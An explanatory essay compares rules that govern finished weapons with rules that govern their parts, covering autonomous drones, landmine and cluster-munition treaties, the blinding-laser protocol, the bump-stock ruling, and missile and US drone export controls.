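# Regulating a Dangerous Weapon as a Whole System or Through Its Parts

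## Weapon systems, their parts, and what a rule can attach to

Governments regulate dangerous weapons at two levels. A whole-system rule applies to the finished weapon and identifies it by its design, function or effect, as the treaties on landmines and blinding lasers do. A component rule applies to a part, material, piece of software or supplier, whether or not anyone ever builds a weapon. Most export controls are component rules. Both kinds of rule leave gaps. Legislators have begun to write rules that apply only to things containing artificial intelligence (AI), which creates a new gap because some weapons can do the same job without AI.

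### One drone and its parts

An operator might send an armed drone over a stretch of road with instructions to attack a certain type of military vehicle. The drone's camera picks up several vehicles, its software matches one of them to the type, and the drone dives on it. The operator chose the type of target and the area, but the drone selected the particular vehicle. This makes it an autonomous weapon system, meaning a weapon that selects and attacks targets without further human intervention once someone activates it. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the laws of war, points out in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026) that the user of such a weapon cannot know in advance exactly what, when or where it will strike.

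The drone has seven parts that matter to a lawmaker: an airframe with its motors and battery, a warhead, a sensor, a processor, recognition software, a radio link and an operator. Boulanin and Verbruggen (2017), in *Mapping the Development of Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, a study for the Stockholm peace research institute SIPRI, group the machinery of any autonomous system into sensing (sensors and the software that interprets their data), deciding (control software) and acting (motors and weapons). Designers can put all of it in one machine or spread it across a network, so the software that recognises the vehicle may run on a computer many kilometres from the drone.

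Lawyers divide the same parts differently. According to Sari (2026), in *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems*, none of the main treaties on armed conflict defines "weapon" in general; they define only particular classes, such as chemical weapons and cluster munitions. But national military manuals closely agree that a weapon is an object or substance designed or intended to kill, injure or do damage, and that a weapon system is the weapon plus the equipment it directly needs to work. On this reading, the warhead is the drone's only weapon, and the sensor, processor and radio are non-weapon components that enable it.

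Definitions differ on whether to include the airframe. The US Navy's handbook excludes launch and delivery platforms, while Australian and Danish guidance includes delivery mechanisms, and Boulanin and Verbruggen include carrier and launch platforms. The Navy's exclusion is difficult to apply to a drone that flies its own warhead into the target, because the platform and the munition are one object. The widest definition is the most useful for comparing rules, as it covers a weapon and whatever it needs to work, including its operators.

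Nearly every part of the drone except the warhead also has a civilian market, which makes these enabling components dual-use items. For example, Tollast (2025) found in *Drones*, a paper for the London defence institute RUSI, that civilian buyers compete so heavily for the permanent magnets in drone motors that NATO countries trying to build up drone production face shortages. Complete aircraft are dual-use as well. Miller, Bresnick and colleagues report in *The U.S. Aerial Drone Market* that lower-cost models with both civilian and military uses now dominate the global commercial market, and that Chinese companies make many of them. The trade site DroneLife describes the typical small drone that a pilot flies by video link as a set of modules, any of which a builder can replace without redesigning the rest.

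Two recognition programs that do the same job in the same drone can differ a good deal in how easily a civilian could get them. Traffic cameras and self-driving cars use software similar to a program that picks out vehicles in video. A library of enemy radar signatures has no close civilian equivalent, and Boulanin and Verbruggen report that governments often classify the data that developers need to train and test military target recognition.

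### Two ways to recognise a target

Some recognition software uses fixed rules. Engineers decide in advance which features identify the target, such as its shape, heat signature or radar emissions, and store them as a target profile. The program then checks whether the sensor data match this profile. Boulanin and Verbruggen date the technique to the 1970s. Typical programs recognize tanks by shape and height, submarines by sound, and missiles by speed or radio emissions. These programs cannot learn new signatures after launch.

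The Harpy, an Israeli loitering munition (a weapon that circles an area until it finds a target), identifies targets by fixed matching. As Sari describes it, the operator launches it into a chosen area, where it searches for radars, compares their emissions with a library of known hostile signatures, and attacks a match without human approval.

The other way is to train a model. Developers give a learning program many examples, such as pictures of tanks and trucks, and it finds statistical patterns that distinguish them. The attraction is that nobody has to write down what distinguishes a tank, but this is also the source of the main worry. People can observe what goes into the model and what comes out, but they have trouble following the steps between, and they cannot be sure how the model will treat an input unlike anything in its training. Fixed matching also has weaknesses, since bad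 weather or a cluttered background sharply raises its rate of false detections.

When Boulanin and Verbruggen wrote in 2017, machine learning for target recognition was still confined to the laboratory. It has since become central to the field. According to *Target recognition*, an overview by the engineering association IEEE, deep learning (training with many-layered networks) has largely replaced template matching for recognising targets in radar images. Template matching still works, though, and weapons that use it remain in service.

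AI is therefore one way to build one part of a weapon system. According to the UN's disarmament office, UNODA, autonomous weapons do not need AI, since designers can give a machine autonomy either through pre-defined actions with specific parameters or through AI that derives its behaviour from data. A weapon can also contain AI for navigation or surveillance, as the ICRC notes, and still leave every choice of target to a person. Whether a weapon contains AI is a separate question from whether it chooses its own targets.

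### What a rule can attach to

A lawmaker who wants to regulate the drone can attach a rule to any of six things. The table lists the trigger for each and the body of law that most often uses it.

| The rule attaches to | It reaches the drone if | Usual body of law |
|---|---|---|
| Finished weapon | the assembled drone belongs to a class that a treaty names | Arms treaties |
| Part | its sensor, processor or software is of a listed type, or is an AI system | Export controls; AI statutes |
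| Function | it can select and attack a target without an operator's approval | Proposed rules on autonomous weapons |
| Use | a commander launches it in a forbidden way or place | Law of armed conflict |
| Purpose | someone makes, holds or ships it, or its parts, for a forbidden end | Criminal law; some arms treaties |
| Supplier | a particular company or country made or sold a part | Procurement rules; trade blacklists |

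Few laws fit a single category. The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty, mostly regulates by weapon type, with separate protocols on mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers, according to Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate 'killer robots'?* (2026). But its protocol on mines defines a mine largely by function, as a munition set off by the presence, proximity or contact of a person or vehicle. That definition is a technology-neutral rule, so it applies regardless of the mine's components.

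Function and purpose are easy to confuse, but a case can depend on which one a rule uses. Suppose a manufacturer sells a drone for remote piloting but includes a mode in which it finds and strikes vehicles on its own. If the rule is based on purpose, the manufacturer can argue that the drone is a remotely piloted aircraft, but that argument fails if the rule is based on capability. In the UN talks on autonomous weapons, the chair of the expert group said in September 2026, according to a UN transcript, that the group's wording is based on what a system can do, regardless of what its designers intended. In November the treaty's member states agreed to spend two years turning the group's work into an instrument, though Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026) reports that they left open whether it will be legally binding.

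The law of armed conflict mainly regulates how weapons are used. Attackers must distinguish civilians from combatants, avoid disproportionate civilian harm and take feasible precautions, whether they use a rifle or a drone. A drone strike that is lawful against a military column in an empty desert may be unlawful in a market town. The law also applies directly to finished weapons by prohibiting any that their users cannot reliably direct at a specific military objective. On the ICRC's reading, this may rule out systems so opaque that nobody can predict their effects.

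A component rule can depend on both the part and its supplier. For example, Section 848 of the US defence authorisation act for 2020 restricts the Pentagon's use of Chinese-made drones and of drones with certain Chinese-made parts. According to Inside Unmanned Systems' *Rebuilding the Supply Chain*, the listed parts include flight controllers, radios, cameras, ground control systems and operating software.

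The other rule belongs to the Federal Communications Commission, the US telecoms regulator, which keeps a "Covered List" of equipment that the government considers a security risk. Its exemption for toy drones depends on the absence of certain parts, limited performance and declared purpose. According to the law firm Steptoe's summary, *FCC Adds Drones to the Covered List*, a toy drone must have no camera or other sensor, no brushless motors and no interface for attaching a payload. It must also fly for less than ten minutes at a time, and its maker must market it as a toy.

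Rules rely most on purpose when the item itself is ordinary. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993, a toxic chemical counts as a chemical weapon unless its holder intends it for a permitted purpose and has a quantity consistent with that purpose, a test lawyers call a purpose criterion. Catch-all controls in export law similarly cover an unlisted item when the exporter knows, or learns from the government, that it is going to a prohibited end use or end user. Criminal law often depends on intent too, and can treat a person who holds ordinary parts for an attack differently from a hobbyist with the same parts. AI statutes start from a part and then often consider how it is used. The European Union's AI Act, for example, applies to AI systems and bases many of its duties on what the provider intends the system to do.

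### Five test cases

These rules are easiest to tell apart by applying each to the same weapons. Five cases are enough to distinguish most of them.

The landmine is the oldest and simplest of these weapons. It lies where a soldier put it and detonates when the weight on it falls within a set range. Boulanin and Verbruggen treat this as a single if-then rule. A landmine contains no AI, and whether it is an autonomous weapon is disputed. The ICRC calls mines "unsophisticated" autonomous weapons, whereas Sari argues that a mine typically just reacts and does not choose between targets.

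The trained drone is the drone over the road, with a machine-learned model to recognise the vehicle. The signature drone has the same airframe, warhead, sensor and radio and receives the same order, but its software recognises the vehicle by comparing the camera image with a stored pattern. A person on the road could not tell the two apart, and the damage is the same if both programs identify the right vehicle.

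In the AI target list case, the AI is outside the weapon. Software called an AI decision-support system analyzes intelligence data and proposes targets, a person approves one, and a crew fires an ordinary missile or shell at it. Israel's Habsora reportedly works this way, cross-referencing phone, image and location data to suggest targets to analysts. By definition, with a decision-support system a person makes at least one decision between the software's output and the strike, but Sari notes that in practice the person may only confirm what the software proposed.

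The last case is the kit, in which all the parts of the signature drone lie unassembled in separate boxes, perhaps from several sellers. No weapon exists yet, and apart from the warhead and the stored signatures, the boxes may hold only things that a hobbyist or a delivery company would buy.

When a rule attaches to one part or feature of a weapon, especially AI, which weapons that do the same harm fall outside it? Does another body of law already cover those weapons?

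## Rules that govern the finished weapon

A maker may be able to avoid a rule on one part of a weapon by building the weapon without that part. A whole-system rule addresses this by regulating the weapon itself. Lawmakers can define the weapons it covers in three ways.

Rules can define a weapon by its design (what it was built to do and how it was built), its function (how it operates in use), or its effect (the harm it causes). The first protocol to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons is an unusually clear example of a rule based on effect. It bans weapons that injure mainly through fragments that X-rays cannot detect in the body, whatever the fragments are made of and whatever kind of weapon throws them. Most definitions combine two of these tests, which matters in borderline cases, where a weapon may have an effect its maker never intended, or may produce through one mechanism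 a result that the law prohibits only through another.

### Mines and who sets them off

Article 2 of the 1997 Mine Ban Convention, reproduced in Mine Action Review's *Anti-Personnel Mine*, defines an anti-personnel mine as one "designed to be exploded by the presence, proximity or contact of a person" that will incapacitate, injure or kill. It defines a mine as a munition meant to be placed under, on or near the ground or another surface. The definition of an anti-personnel mine depends almost entirely on the victim setting it off, and does not mention size, casing, explosive or sensor.

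The convention does not cover a mine that a hidden soldier fires by hand when a patrol comes into view, because the soldier explodes it and not the patrol. It does cover the same device left behind with a tripwire, though the blast may be identical. This distinction still matches the harm fairly well, since anti-personnel mines keep working after the soldiers have gone and explode whether a civilian or a soldier triggers them. According to Human Rights Watch's *Landmines* (2026), mines and other leftover explosives killed or injured at least 6,929 people in 2025, and about 84 percent of those whose status was known were civilians.

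The definition covers mines that nobody drafting it in 1997 had in mind. The National's *Landmine casualties hit five-year high as refugees return to Syria* (2026) reports that Ukraine has been producing and using 3D-printed mines dropped from drones. An ICRC paper (2019) for the convention's review conference applies the definition to improvised devices. The definition would also cover a mine with a trained model in its sensor. On some accounts even an ordinary mine is an autonomous weapon, in which case the convention bans one class of autonomous weapons without mentioning autonomy.

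The word "designed" weakens the definition in Article 2, because someone who turns an artillery shell into a mine can argue that nobody designed the shell to explode when a person came near it. Canada's statute, as published by Justice Canada, closes off that argument by using "designed, altered or intended" instead, and it requires only that the mine be capable of injuring someone. Article 2 also exempts anti-vehicle mines fitted with anti-handling devices, which explode the mine when somebody tampers with it. Such a mine can kill a person who disturbs it, but it stays outside the ban because its maker meant it for vehicles.

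A drone that finds a vehicle from the air and dives on it is not a mine, because nobody has placed it. If the drone lands beside the road and waits for someone to come close, it comes closer to the definition. Whether it is a mine would then depend on whether landing counts as being placed, and on whether a pilot watching by video gives the order to explode. It would not matter whether the drone's software uses a stored pattern or a trained model.

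### Cluster munitions and the five conditions

Cluster munitions open in the air and scatter explosive bomblets, called submunitions, over a wide area. Bomblets that fail to explode lie around for years like mines. Diplomats working on a ban first described the weapons by their effect. According to Ireland's Department of Foreign Affairs' *Final Document of Convention on Cluster Munitions* (2008), a conference in Wellington in February 2008 called for a treaty prohibiting cluster munitions "that cause unacceptable harm to civilians", a phrase that leaves open which ones do. The United Nations text of the convention negotiated in Dublin three months later defines a cluster munition by its design, as a conventional munition that disperses or releases explosive submunitions of less than 20 kilograms each.

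Some munitions of this kind are exempt. The exemption, which *Definition of cluster munition and related terms* (2010) carries into British law, applies only if a munition meets all five of these conditions:

- it holds fewer than ten explosive submunitions;
- each of them weighs more than four kilograms;
- each can detect and engage a single target object;
- each has an electronic mechanism for destroying itself;
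- each also has an electronic feature for deactivating itself.

The third condition gives a government that wants to keep something like a cluster shell a legal reason to automate it. To be exempt from the ban, a submunition must find its own target after release, which makes it more autonomous than the bomblet it replaces. Germany's SMArt 155 artillery shell, for instance, releases two submunitions that each search the ground for a vehicle, and governments generally treat it as lawful under the convention.

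The exemption is defensible on humanitarian grounds. Its stated aim is to avoid indiscriminate area effects and the danger from unexploded submunitions, and two devices that are each designed to detect a tank and otherwise destroy themselves probably do less harm to a village than dozens of scattered bomblets. But the conditions are only indirect measures of harm. The convention sets no maximum failure rate and no standard for how reliably a sensor must distinguish a tank from a bus. A munition with a poor sensor can meet all five conditions, while one with ten excellent submunitions fails the first. The fourth and fifth conditions also require electronic features, so a mechanical fuse that does the same job would not satisfy them.

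The ban has held among the states that accepted it. Human Rights Watch's *Cluster Munitions* (2026) found no confirmed use by any state party since 2008. It counted at least 1,063 people killed or injured worldwide in 2025, most of them in Ukraine, according to Reuters' *Cluster bomb casualties near record, driven by war in Ukraine*. Neither Russia nor Ukraine is a party, and both use the weapons. It is hard to tell how much of the restraint comes from the treaty, since states with no plans to use cluster munitions had the least reason not to join.

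### Lasers and what the designer meant

The United Nations' *Protocol on Blinding Laser Weapons* (1995), or Protocol IV to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, bans the use of laser weapons "specifically designed" to blind people permanently, whether that is their only purpose in combat or one of several. A maker therefore cannot defend a blinding laser on the ground that it also does something else.

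Protocol IV depends largely on what a laser was designed to do, because a rule based on capability would have covered too much. Looking directly at even a low-power beam can destroy the part of the retina that sees fine detail, according to the Federation of American Scientists. A ban on every laser able to blind would therefore have included the range-finders and target markers that armies already used. The protocol does not ban these devices, and its third article excludes blinding that happens as a side effect of a legitimate military use. It also protects only the naked eye and the eye behind ordinary glasses, so it does not cover a laser meant to blind a gunner looking through a magnifying sight.

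The drawback is that the law can treat two lasers with the same beam differently because their makers intended different uses. In *China's LY-1 Laser Weapon under Protocol IV*, Hera, Daniel and Miftahur (2026) class the LY-1 as dual-use. If its makers built such a laser to burn drones and disable sensors, Protocol IV does not prohibit it, however dangerous it is to a sailor who looks towards it. Parties to the protocol must still take all feasible precautions against blinding people, including training their troops.

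Protocol IV also bans fewer acts than the Mine Ban Convention. The Convention, in the text on the site of UNMAS, the UN's mine action service, forbids its parties to develop, produce, acquire, stockpile, transfer or use anti-personnel mines under any circumstances. Protocol IV forbids only use and transfer, so a party could build and stockpile blinding lasers without breaking it.

### Machine guns and the word "function"

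American courts have had to interpret a gun law that defines a weapon by its function. The National Firearms Act of 1934 defines a machine gun as a weapon that shoots more than one shot "automatically", without manual reloading, "by a single function of the trigger". A bump stock lets a semi-automatic rifle slide back and forth against the shooter's still finger, so the recoil from one shot helps fire the next. In October 2017 a gunman with bump stocks on his rifles killed 58 people and wounded more than 500 at a concert in Las Vegas. The federal firearms bureau, ATF, had concluded more than ten times that rifles with bump stocks were not machine guns. In 2018 it reversed its position and ordered owners to destroy the devices or hand them in.

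In *Garland v. Cargill* (2024), the U.S. Supreme Court voted 6–3 to strike down the federal rule that classified bump stocks as machine guns. Justice Thomas, writing for the majority, took "function of the trigger" to mean the physical movement by which the trigger fires the gun. With a bump stock, the trigger must still reset between shots, so each shot requires a separate function. He added that the shooter must keep pushing the rifle forward with the other hand, and that firing that needs this extra work is not automatic. Justice Sotomayor, in dissent, read the phrase in terms of what the shooter does. On her reading, one pull starts the burst, and pressing the rifle forward is no different in kind from holding down the trigger of an M16.

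Neither reading depends on the rate of fire, which is similar for a rifle with a bump stock and a machinegun. According to the dissent, an ordinary person with an AR-15 fires about 60 rounds a minute and a professional up to 180. A bump stock raises the rate to between 400 and 800, and a military M16 fires 700 to 950. Justice Alito joined the majority but accepted that a bump stock can give a rifle "the same lethal effect as a machinegun", and that the Congress of 1934 would have seen no material difference between the two. He still thought the text was clear, and that Congress could amend it.

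The majority pointed out that Congress could have based its definition on rate of fire, which would have covered the bump stock. But a skilled shooter can get a similar effect from an unmodified rifle by bracing the trigger finger and using the recoil to fire repeatedly. A limit on how fast a rifle can possibly fire might therefore cover ordinary semi-automatic rifles that Congress chose not to restrict, so the drafter would have to specify what kind of shooter the limit assumes.

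Congress has not amended the law. Four days after the ruling, Senate Republicans blocked a bill to outlaw bump stocks (Jalonick, 2024, *Republicans block bill to outlaw bump stocks for rifles*). In May 2026 ATF removed bump stocks from its regulations. In its Federal Register notice (2026), ATF assumes that makers will produce 62,084 a year and says this is probably an underestimate.

The same dispute could arise over autonomous weapons if their definition depends on the absence of further human intervention. A maker could require the operator to hold down a button while the drone searches for a target. The majority's reasoning about the shooter's forward push suggests that a court might count holding the button as intervention.

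### The case for regulating the whole weapon

The argument for whole-system rules is that lawmakers can name the harm they want to prevent, so the rules apply whatever the weapon contains. Makers then couldn't avoid the rules by swapping parts, and nobody would have to update a list of parts each time engineers find a new component.

The first step is sound for weapons that are harmful by design, and mines are the best example. It is weaker for weapons whose harm depends on how people use them. According to Reuters, Russia maintains that cluster munitions are lawful and that improper use causes the humanitarian problems. The claim is self-serving, but it does matter where an army fires them. The best answer to Russia is that unexploded submunitions stay dangerous however careful the user was. That answer does not apply to a drone that explodes on impact, because the harm to civilians depends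 much more on where and when someone launches it.

The second step is the weakest. The two conventions, Protocol IV and the firearms act all rely on criteria other than harm alone, such as who sets off the explosion, how many submunitions there are, what the designer intended or how the trigger moves. Nobody can observe a weapon's effect on civilians until somebody has used it, but a manufacturer needs to know beforehand whether the product is legal. Drafters therefore pick features that an engineer can check in a workshop, and any such feature leaves room for a weapon that falls just outside the definition.

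When a weapon is redesigned to fall just outside a legal definition, it matters whether it still does the harm the rule was meant to prevent. A hand-fired mine mostly does not, since a soldier must watch the path. The exempt cluster shell is a compromise because it leaves fewer duds and strikes a narrower area but requires trusting a sensor. The bump stock plainly still does the harm, and one manufacturer advertised its product as "the closest you can get to full auto and still be legal". Redesigning a weapon around a definition is therefore not necessarily a failure of the rule, and the five conditions on cluster munitions exist to encourage it.

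The argument that swapping parts does not evade a whole-system rule holds to the extent that the rule's defining feature does not depend on parts. Ukraine's printed mines, for example, still count as mines. The cluster munition exemption requires certain electronic features, so it is partly a parts list within a whole-system rule.

### Late rules and weak checks

Governments tend to regulate finished weapons after the weapons have done harm. Congress regulated machine guns in 1934, after gangsters had used them for years, and the Mine Ban Convention followed decades of mine-laying. At least 65 states still have land that contains mines or probably does, according to The National, which is why the convention also requires its parties to clear minefields and help victims. Protocol IV is the exception, because governments agreed on it before blinding lasers had become a common weapon of war.

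They also apply late in each weapon's life. A ban on mines does not cover most of the materials and machinery used to make them, and when a box of parts becomes a mine is a separate legal question. Poland gave notice in August 2025 that it was leaving the Mine Ban Convention. According to Human Rights Watch's *Landmines* (2025), a withdrawal takes effect after six months unless the state is by then in an armed conflict. The National reports that Poland intends to acquire almost 15 million anti-personnel mines from domestic manufacturers, starting in 2026. Finland, which also left, plans to begin producing a million in 2028. Although the treaty had removed both countries' mines, they evidently kept the industrial capacity to make more.

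Compliance is easiest to check when the forbidden feature is physical. Inspectors can open a mine to see what sets it off, and people can count and destroy a stockpile. Human Rights Watch reports that 94 parties to the Mine Ban Convention have finished destroying their stocks, totaling more than 55 million mines, and that Greece and Ukraine still hold mines in breach of the treaty. Most of this information comes from the parties' own reports, supplemented by campaigners and by evidence such as the social media photographs and videos that have indicated new Ukrainian use. The convention has no standing inspectorate, though parties can seek clarification from one another and send fact-finding missions.

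Protocol IV has weaker checks, and compliance is harder to judge because an inspector who examined a laser would still need to know what its designers intended. Procedural disagreements prevented the convention it belongs to from holding its scheduled November 2026 review of how states carry out their obligations, A News reported. A rule on autonomous weapons would be even harder to check from the outside, since the feature that matters may be a mode in the software.

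### Exemptions as the price of agreement

Defenders of narrow definitions reply that the alternative was often no treaty, or one without the most important states. The history of Protocol IV supports them. In January 1995 Michael Matheson, a US State Department lawyer, told other delegations that his government thought a protocol on blinding lasers was inadvisable because it would interfere with legitimate battlefield uses of lasers. Nine months later the states agreed on a protocol. Laser Focus World's *Vienna meeting sets ban on blinding laser weapons* notes that the wording still allowed lasers for use against optical and electro-optical equipment. The United States later joined.

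Membership today fits the same account, though only in part.

| Treaty | What it leaves lawful | States bound | Position of China, India, Russia and the US |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mine Ban Convention, 1997 | Hand-fired mines; mines designed for vehicles | 162 (November 2026) | All four outside |
| Convention on Cluster Munitions, 2008 | Munitions that meet all five conditions | 112 (September 2026) | All four outside |
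| Protocol IV, 1995 | Lasers not designed to blind; making and storing those that are | 111 (March 2025) | All four inside |

The figure for Protocol IV comes from UNODA's *High Contracting Parties and Signatories CCW*, and the parent convention had 128 parties on the same date. Vanguardia's *Revela informe que las muertes por bombas de racimo se triplicaron* shows that the 124 members Human Rights Watch gives for the cluster treaty include 12 states that have signed but not ratified it.

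The narrowest rule, Protocol IV's ban on blinding lasers, is the only one that all four powers accepted. When the United States asked in 1997 for an exception for its mines in Korea, the other negotiators refused, and it never joined the Mine Ban Treaty. In 2008 the parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which include all four powers, negotiated over cluster munitions for nearly seven weeks without reaching agreement. But the broadest of the three rules has the most members, so narrow wording does not attract states in general. The exemption in the cluster munitions treaty did not bring in any of the four powers. At most it made joining easier for countries such as Germany, France and Sweden, whose industries made sensor-guided submunitions and which all became parties. Blinding lasers were also easy to give up, since no army relied on them. Three treaties are too few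 to separate the effect of narrow wording from that of a weapon's low military value, but the reply that agreement required narrow wording looks right about Protocol IV and only plausible about cluster munitions.

States can also withdraw from these treaties or try to suspend them. Estonia, Finland, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland were the first states to leave the Mine Ban Convention, in 2025 and 2026, citing the threat from Russia. Lithuania had already left the cluster munitions treaty in March 2025. Ukraine announced in July 2025 that it was suspending the Mine Ban Convention for the duration of its war, but Human Rights Watch holds that the treaty does not permit this and that Ukraine remains fully bound. Lebanon, by contrast, joined the convention in May 2026, during a conflict. Human Rights Watch's *Lebanon Joins Mine Ban Treaty* (2026) gives 1 November as the date the treaty came into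 force there.

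## Rules that govern the parts

A ban on a finished weapon leaves most of the factories and materials used to make it unregulated. A component rule can apply much earlier, when a firm asks to ship a sensor or a machine tool, before anyone has assembled a weapon. But it also restricts goods that most buyers use harmlessly, which is justified only if withholding the part also keeps buyers from getting the weapon.

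### When controlling a part works

Regulating a weapon through one of its parts is likely to work under five conditions. The weapon must need the part, or builders will leave it out. Few suppliers should be able to make the part, or a refused buyer will go to another. The part should be hard to replace with something else that does the same job. Officials must be able to tell the dangerous version from ordinary civilian goods, or they will have to license everything or let everything through. Someone must also be able to track the part after the sale, because a licensed buyer has only promised where it will go.

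Fissile material, the uranium or plutonium that sustains a nuclear explosion, meets these conditions unusually well. Every known nuclear arsenal depends on it, and producing it takes large, expensive plants that few states have. Inspectors can measure how far a plant has enriched its uranium, which lets them tell ordinary reactor fuel from material usable in a weapon. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, the International Atomic Energy Agency checks the nuclear material of states without nuclear weapons against written accounts, so diverted material can show up as a shortfall.

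Controls on nuclear material are an imperfect way to control nuclear weapons. A plant that enriches uranium for power stations can enrich it further for weapons, so inspectors have to watch the plant as well as the material. North Korea joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, then left it and built weapons.

The electronics in a small drone meet almost none of the conditions. A drone needs motors, a battery and a radio, but many companies make interchangeable versions that work in both civilian and armed drones, and nobody tracks them after the sale. Investigators at Conflict Armament Research keep finding Western commercial parts in the Russian weapons they take apart. The United States is also badly placed to withhold such parts. According to DLA Piper's *Two US drone actions reshape export controls and import tariffs* (2026), American drone makers depend heavily on foreign motors,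 speed controllers and lithium-ion batteries.

A few drone parts, such as high-grade thermal cameras and precision gyroscopes, are better suited to regulation because fewer firms can make them. Export officials have therefore tended to control either large, long-range aircraft or a short list of sensitive parts.

### Missiles, large drones and the 300-kilometre line

The Missile Technology Control Regime (MTCR) covers both whole systems and parts. The United States and six other countries set it up in 1987 to slow the spread of missiles and drones that could deliver nuclear, biological or chemical weapons. It now has 35 partners. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S.-Proposed Missile Technology Control Regime Changes* (2025) describes it as an informal, voluntary arrangement, which each partner carries out through its own laws.

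The Missile Technology Control Regime's control list has two categories. Category I contains complete rockets and drones that can carry at least 500 kilograms for at least 300 kilometres, along with their major subsystems and related software. Partner countries are supposed to apply a "strong presumption to deny" these exports, whatever their intended use, and never to export the factories that make them. Category II contains less sensitive items, including dual-use components and complete drones that can fly 300 kilometres with any payload. Partner countries have more freedom to approve these.

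Under the MTCR's *Guidelines for Transfer*, a system that contains a Category I item also counts as Category I, unless the item cannot be separated, removed or duplicated. The exception exists because a buyer gains little from a sensitive part that cannot be taken out or copied.

The range and payload test does not depend on what a drone is for, so a large unarmed surveillance drone falls into the same category as a cruise missile. American manufacturers disliked this, and from 2017 the US government proposed looser terms to its partners. In July 2020 it loosened its own policy by treating some Category I drones that cannot exceed 800 kilometres an hour as Category II. The Biden administration kept the policy.

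In September 2025 the State Department went further and said it would review drone exports much as it reviews exports of crewed fighter aircraft, though the drones themselves had not changed. Gordon (2025), in *US reinterprets arms control pact to ease military drone exports*, gives the F-16 as the comparison. The comparison matters because the regime's stated purpose excludes crewed aircraft, and the State Department decides on fighter sales case by case, with no presumption of denial. Kuramitsu (2025) reports in *U.S. Reinterprets MTCR Rules to Fast Track Drone Sales* that Reuters expected the change to open the way for Saudi Arabia to buy more than 100 MQ-9 Reapers.

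The best argument for the change is that large drones are no longer scarce. According to press and expert reports, China and the United Arab Emirates export Category I drones. Neither is a partner, though China agreed in 1992 to follow the guidelines. In reports from 2014 and 2018, RAND, a US research institute, also played down the danger that buyers would convert such drones into cruise missiles. But Vann Van Diepen, a former State Department official, warned in 2018 that loosening the rules for drones could justify loosening them for conventionally armed missiles. Dent and Rumley, of the Washington Institute, welcome the reinterpretation but want updated nonproliferation standards to go with it.

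Van Diepen's point is harder to dismiss than the worry about conversion. If one partner can move a weapon out of the strict category by choosing a different comparison, the others can too, and a voluntary regime has no court to stop them.

### A drone's parts and its legal class

Most drones are too small for Category I. In the United States, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) controls exports of dual-use items, while the State Department controls exports of arms, which it lists on the US Munitions List. Until 2026, BIS applied national security controls to drones that could operate beyond the pilot's sight and could either fly for an hour or fly for 30 minutes and stay stable in gusts of about 46 kilometres an hour.

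Those thresholds covered most commercial drones on sale. In January 2026 BIS eased the controls on drones that fly for less than an hour, citing "broad foreign availability" in its Federal Register notice. In August its final rule raised the endurance threshold to three hours and dropped the wind test (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2026). BIS had concluded that the know-how behind drones with an hour's endurance was widespread, taught in universities and available in open-source communities.

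Accounts of the August rule by the law firms Steptoe and Wilson Sonsini suggest that an exporter with a drone of this kind should ask these questions in turn:

1. Is the drone on the US Munitions List? If so, the State Department's arms rules apply instead.
2. Did the maker design or modify it for a military customer, with at least one feature that a civilian version would lack? If so, the exporter should check whether it counts as a military aircraft, however minor the feature.
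3. Can it fly 300 kilometres or more? If so, missile technology controls apply.
4. Can it stay in the air for three hours or more? If so, national security controls apply.
5. Does it contain a listed camera, laser, radar, accelerometer or gyroscope? If so, national security controls apply however briefly it flies.

If the answer to all five questions is no, the drone needs no licence for most destinations, though BIS still restricts sales to embargoed countries and to certain buyers and uses.

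One detachable part can change how the law classes a whole drone. The maker of a survey drone that flies for 40 minutes with an ordinary camera can now ship it to most of the world without a licence. If the maker fits one of the listed thermal imagers, it needs a licence for every country except Australia, Canada and the United Kingdom. The requirement ends if the maker takes the imager off.

BIS says it wants to stop adversaries from buying cheap drones for their "high-performance, easily-removable payloads." The rule is sensible for that purpose, because the listed sensors are much harder to obtain than a drone's motors. It does much less to keep armed drones from an adversary, who could buy the bare aircraft and fit a camera from another country. Flight time is also a poor measure of danger, since an attack drone may need to fly for only a few minutes.

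If a maker exported the trained drone and the signature drone without their warheads, the questions about range, endurance and sensors would have the same answers for both. None of these questions concerns how the software recognises a vehicle. The question about military features might cover both drones, whether they use a trained model or a stored pattern, because few civilian customers want a mode for finding military vehicles.

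BIS tightened the rules for some drones as it eased them for others. Some short-flying models had been barely controlled because they did not meet the old criteria. They are now listed by name on the Commerce Control List, so their makers must check for military buyers and uses in countries such as China. Cassidy Levy Kent's *BIS Further Eases Export Controls for Drones* (2026) notes that BIS also relaxed controls on minor parts for military drones, including brackets, carrying cases, chargers and propellers.

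Thermal imagers also affect import tariffs. On the day the export rule took effect, President Trump announced tariffs of 25 percent on most small drones and 100 percent on any with a thermal imager, according to Arnold & Porter's *BIS Issues Final Rule Easing Drone Export Controls* (2026). Lower rates apply to imports from some allies.

### Design tests and catch-all controls

No list can name every bracket and cable in a weapon, so many entries end with a general phrase covering parts "specially designed" for the listed item. The phrase resembles "specifically designed" in the treaty on blinding lasers, but US regulators have defined it in much more detail. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Specially Designed FAQs* (2014) calls their method "catch and release".

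eCFR's *Specially designed*, the definition in the arms rules, has two steps. The first covers almost any part for use in or with a controlled item, and the second releases parts that fit one of several exclusions. Screws, springs and wire are always released, and so is a part equivalent to one already in production for uncontrolled goods. A part is also released if documents from the time of its development show that the maker meant it for general use, or for both controlled and uncontrolled products.

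In the guidance's example, a manufacturer reshapes a civilian aircraft's fuel pump to fit a military aircraft. The pump is released if only its fit has changed, but that exclusion does not apply if its performance has changed as well.

The exclusion for parts already in production applies regardless of why a part was first developed. A component that began in a controlled item can stop being controlled once an ordinary pickup truck uses the same one. Inspectors therefore don't have to establish what a designer intended, as they do with blinding lasers. But a part can leave the list because civilians have started using it, even if weapons need it as much as before. In removing it, regulators accept that they can no longer distinguish the parts military buyers use from those everyone else uses.

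Catch-all controls depend on who wants an item and for what purpose. Under the MTCR guidelines, partners must require a licence even for an unlisted item once the government has told the exporter that the item may be intended for delivering nuclear, biological or chemical weapons. Similarly, under the August drone rule, a small drone that needs no licence for export to a farmer in Brazil needs one for export to a military user in China.

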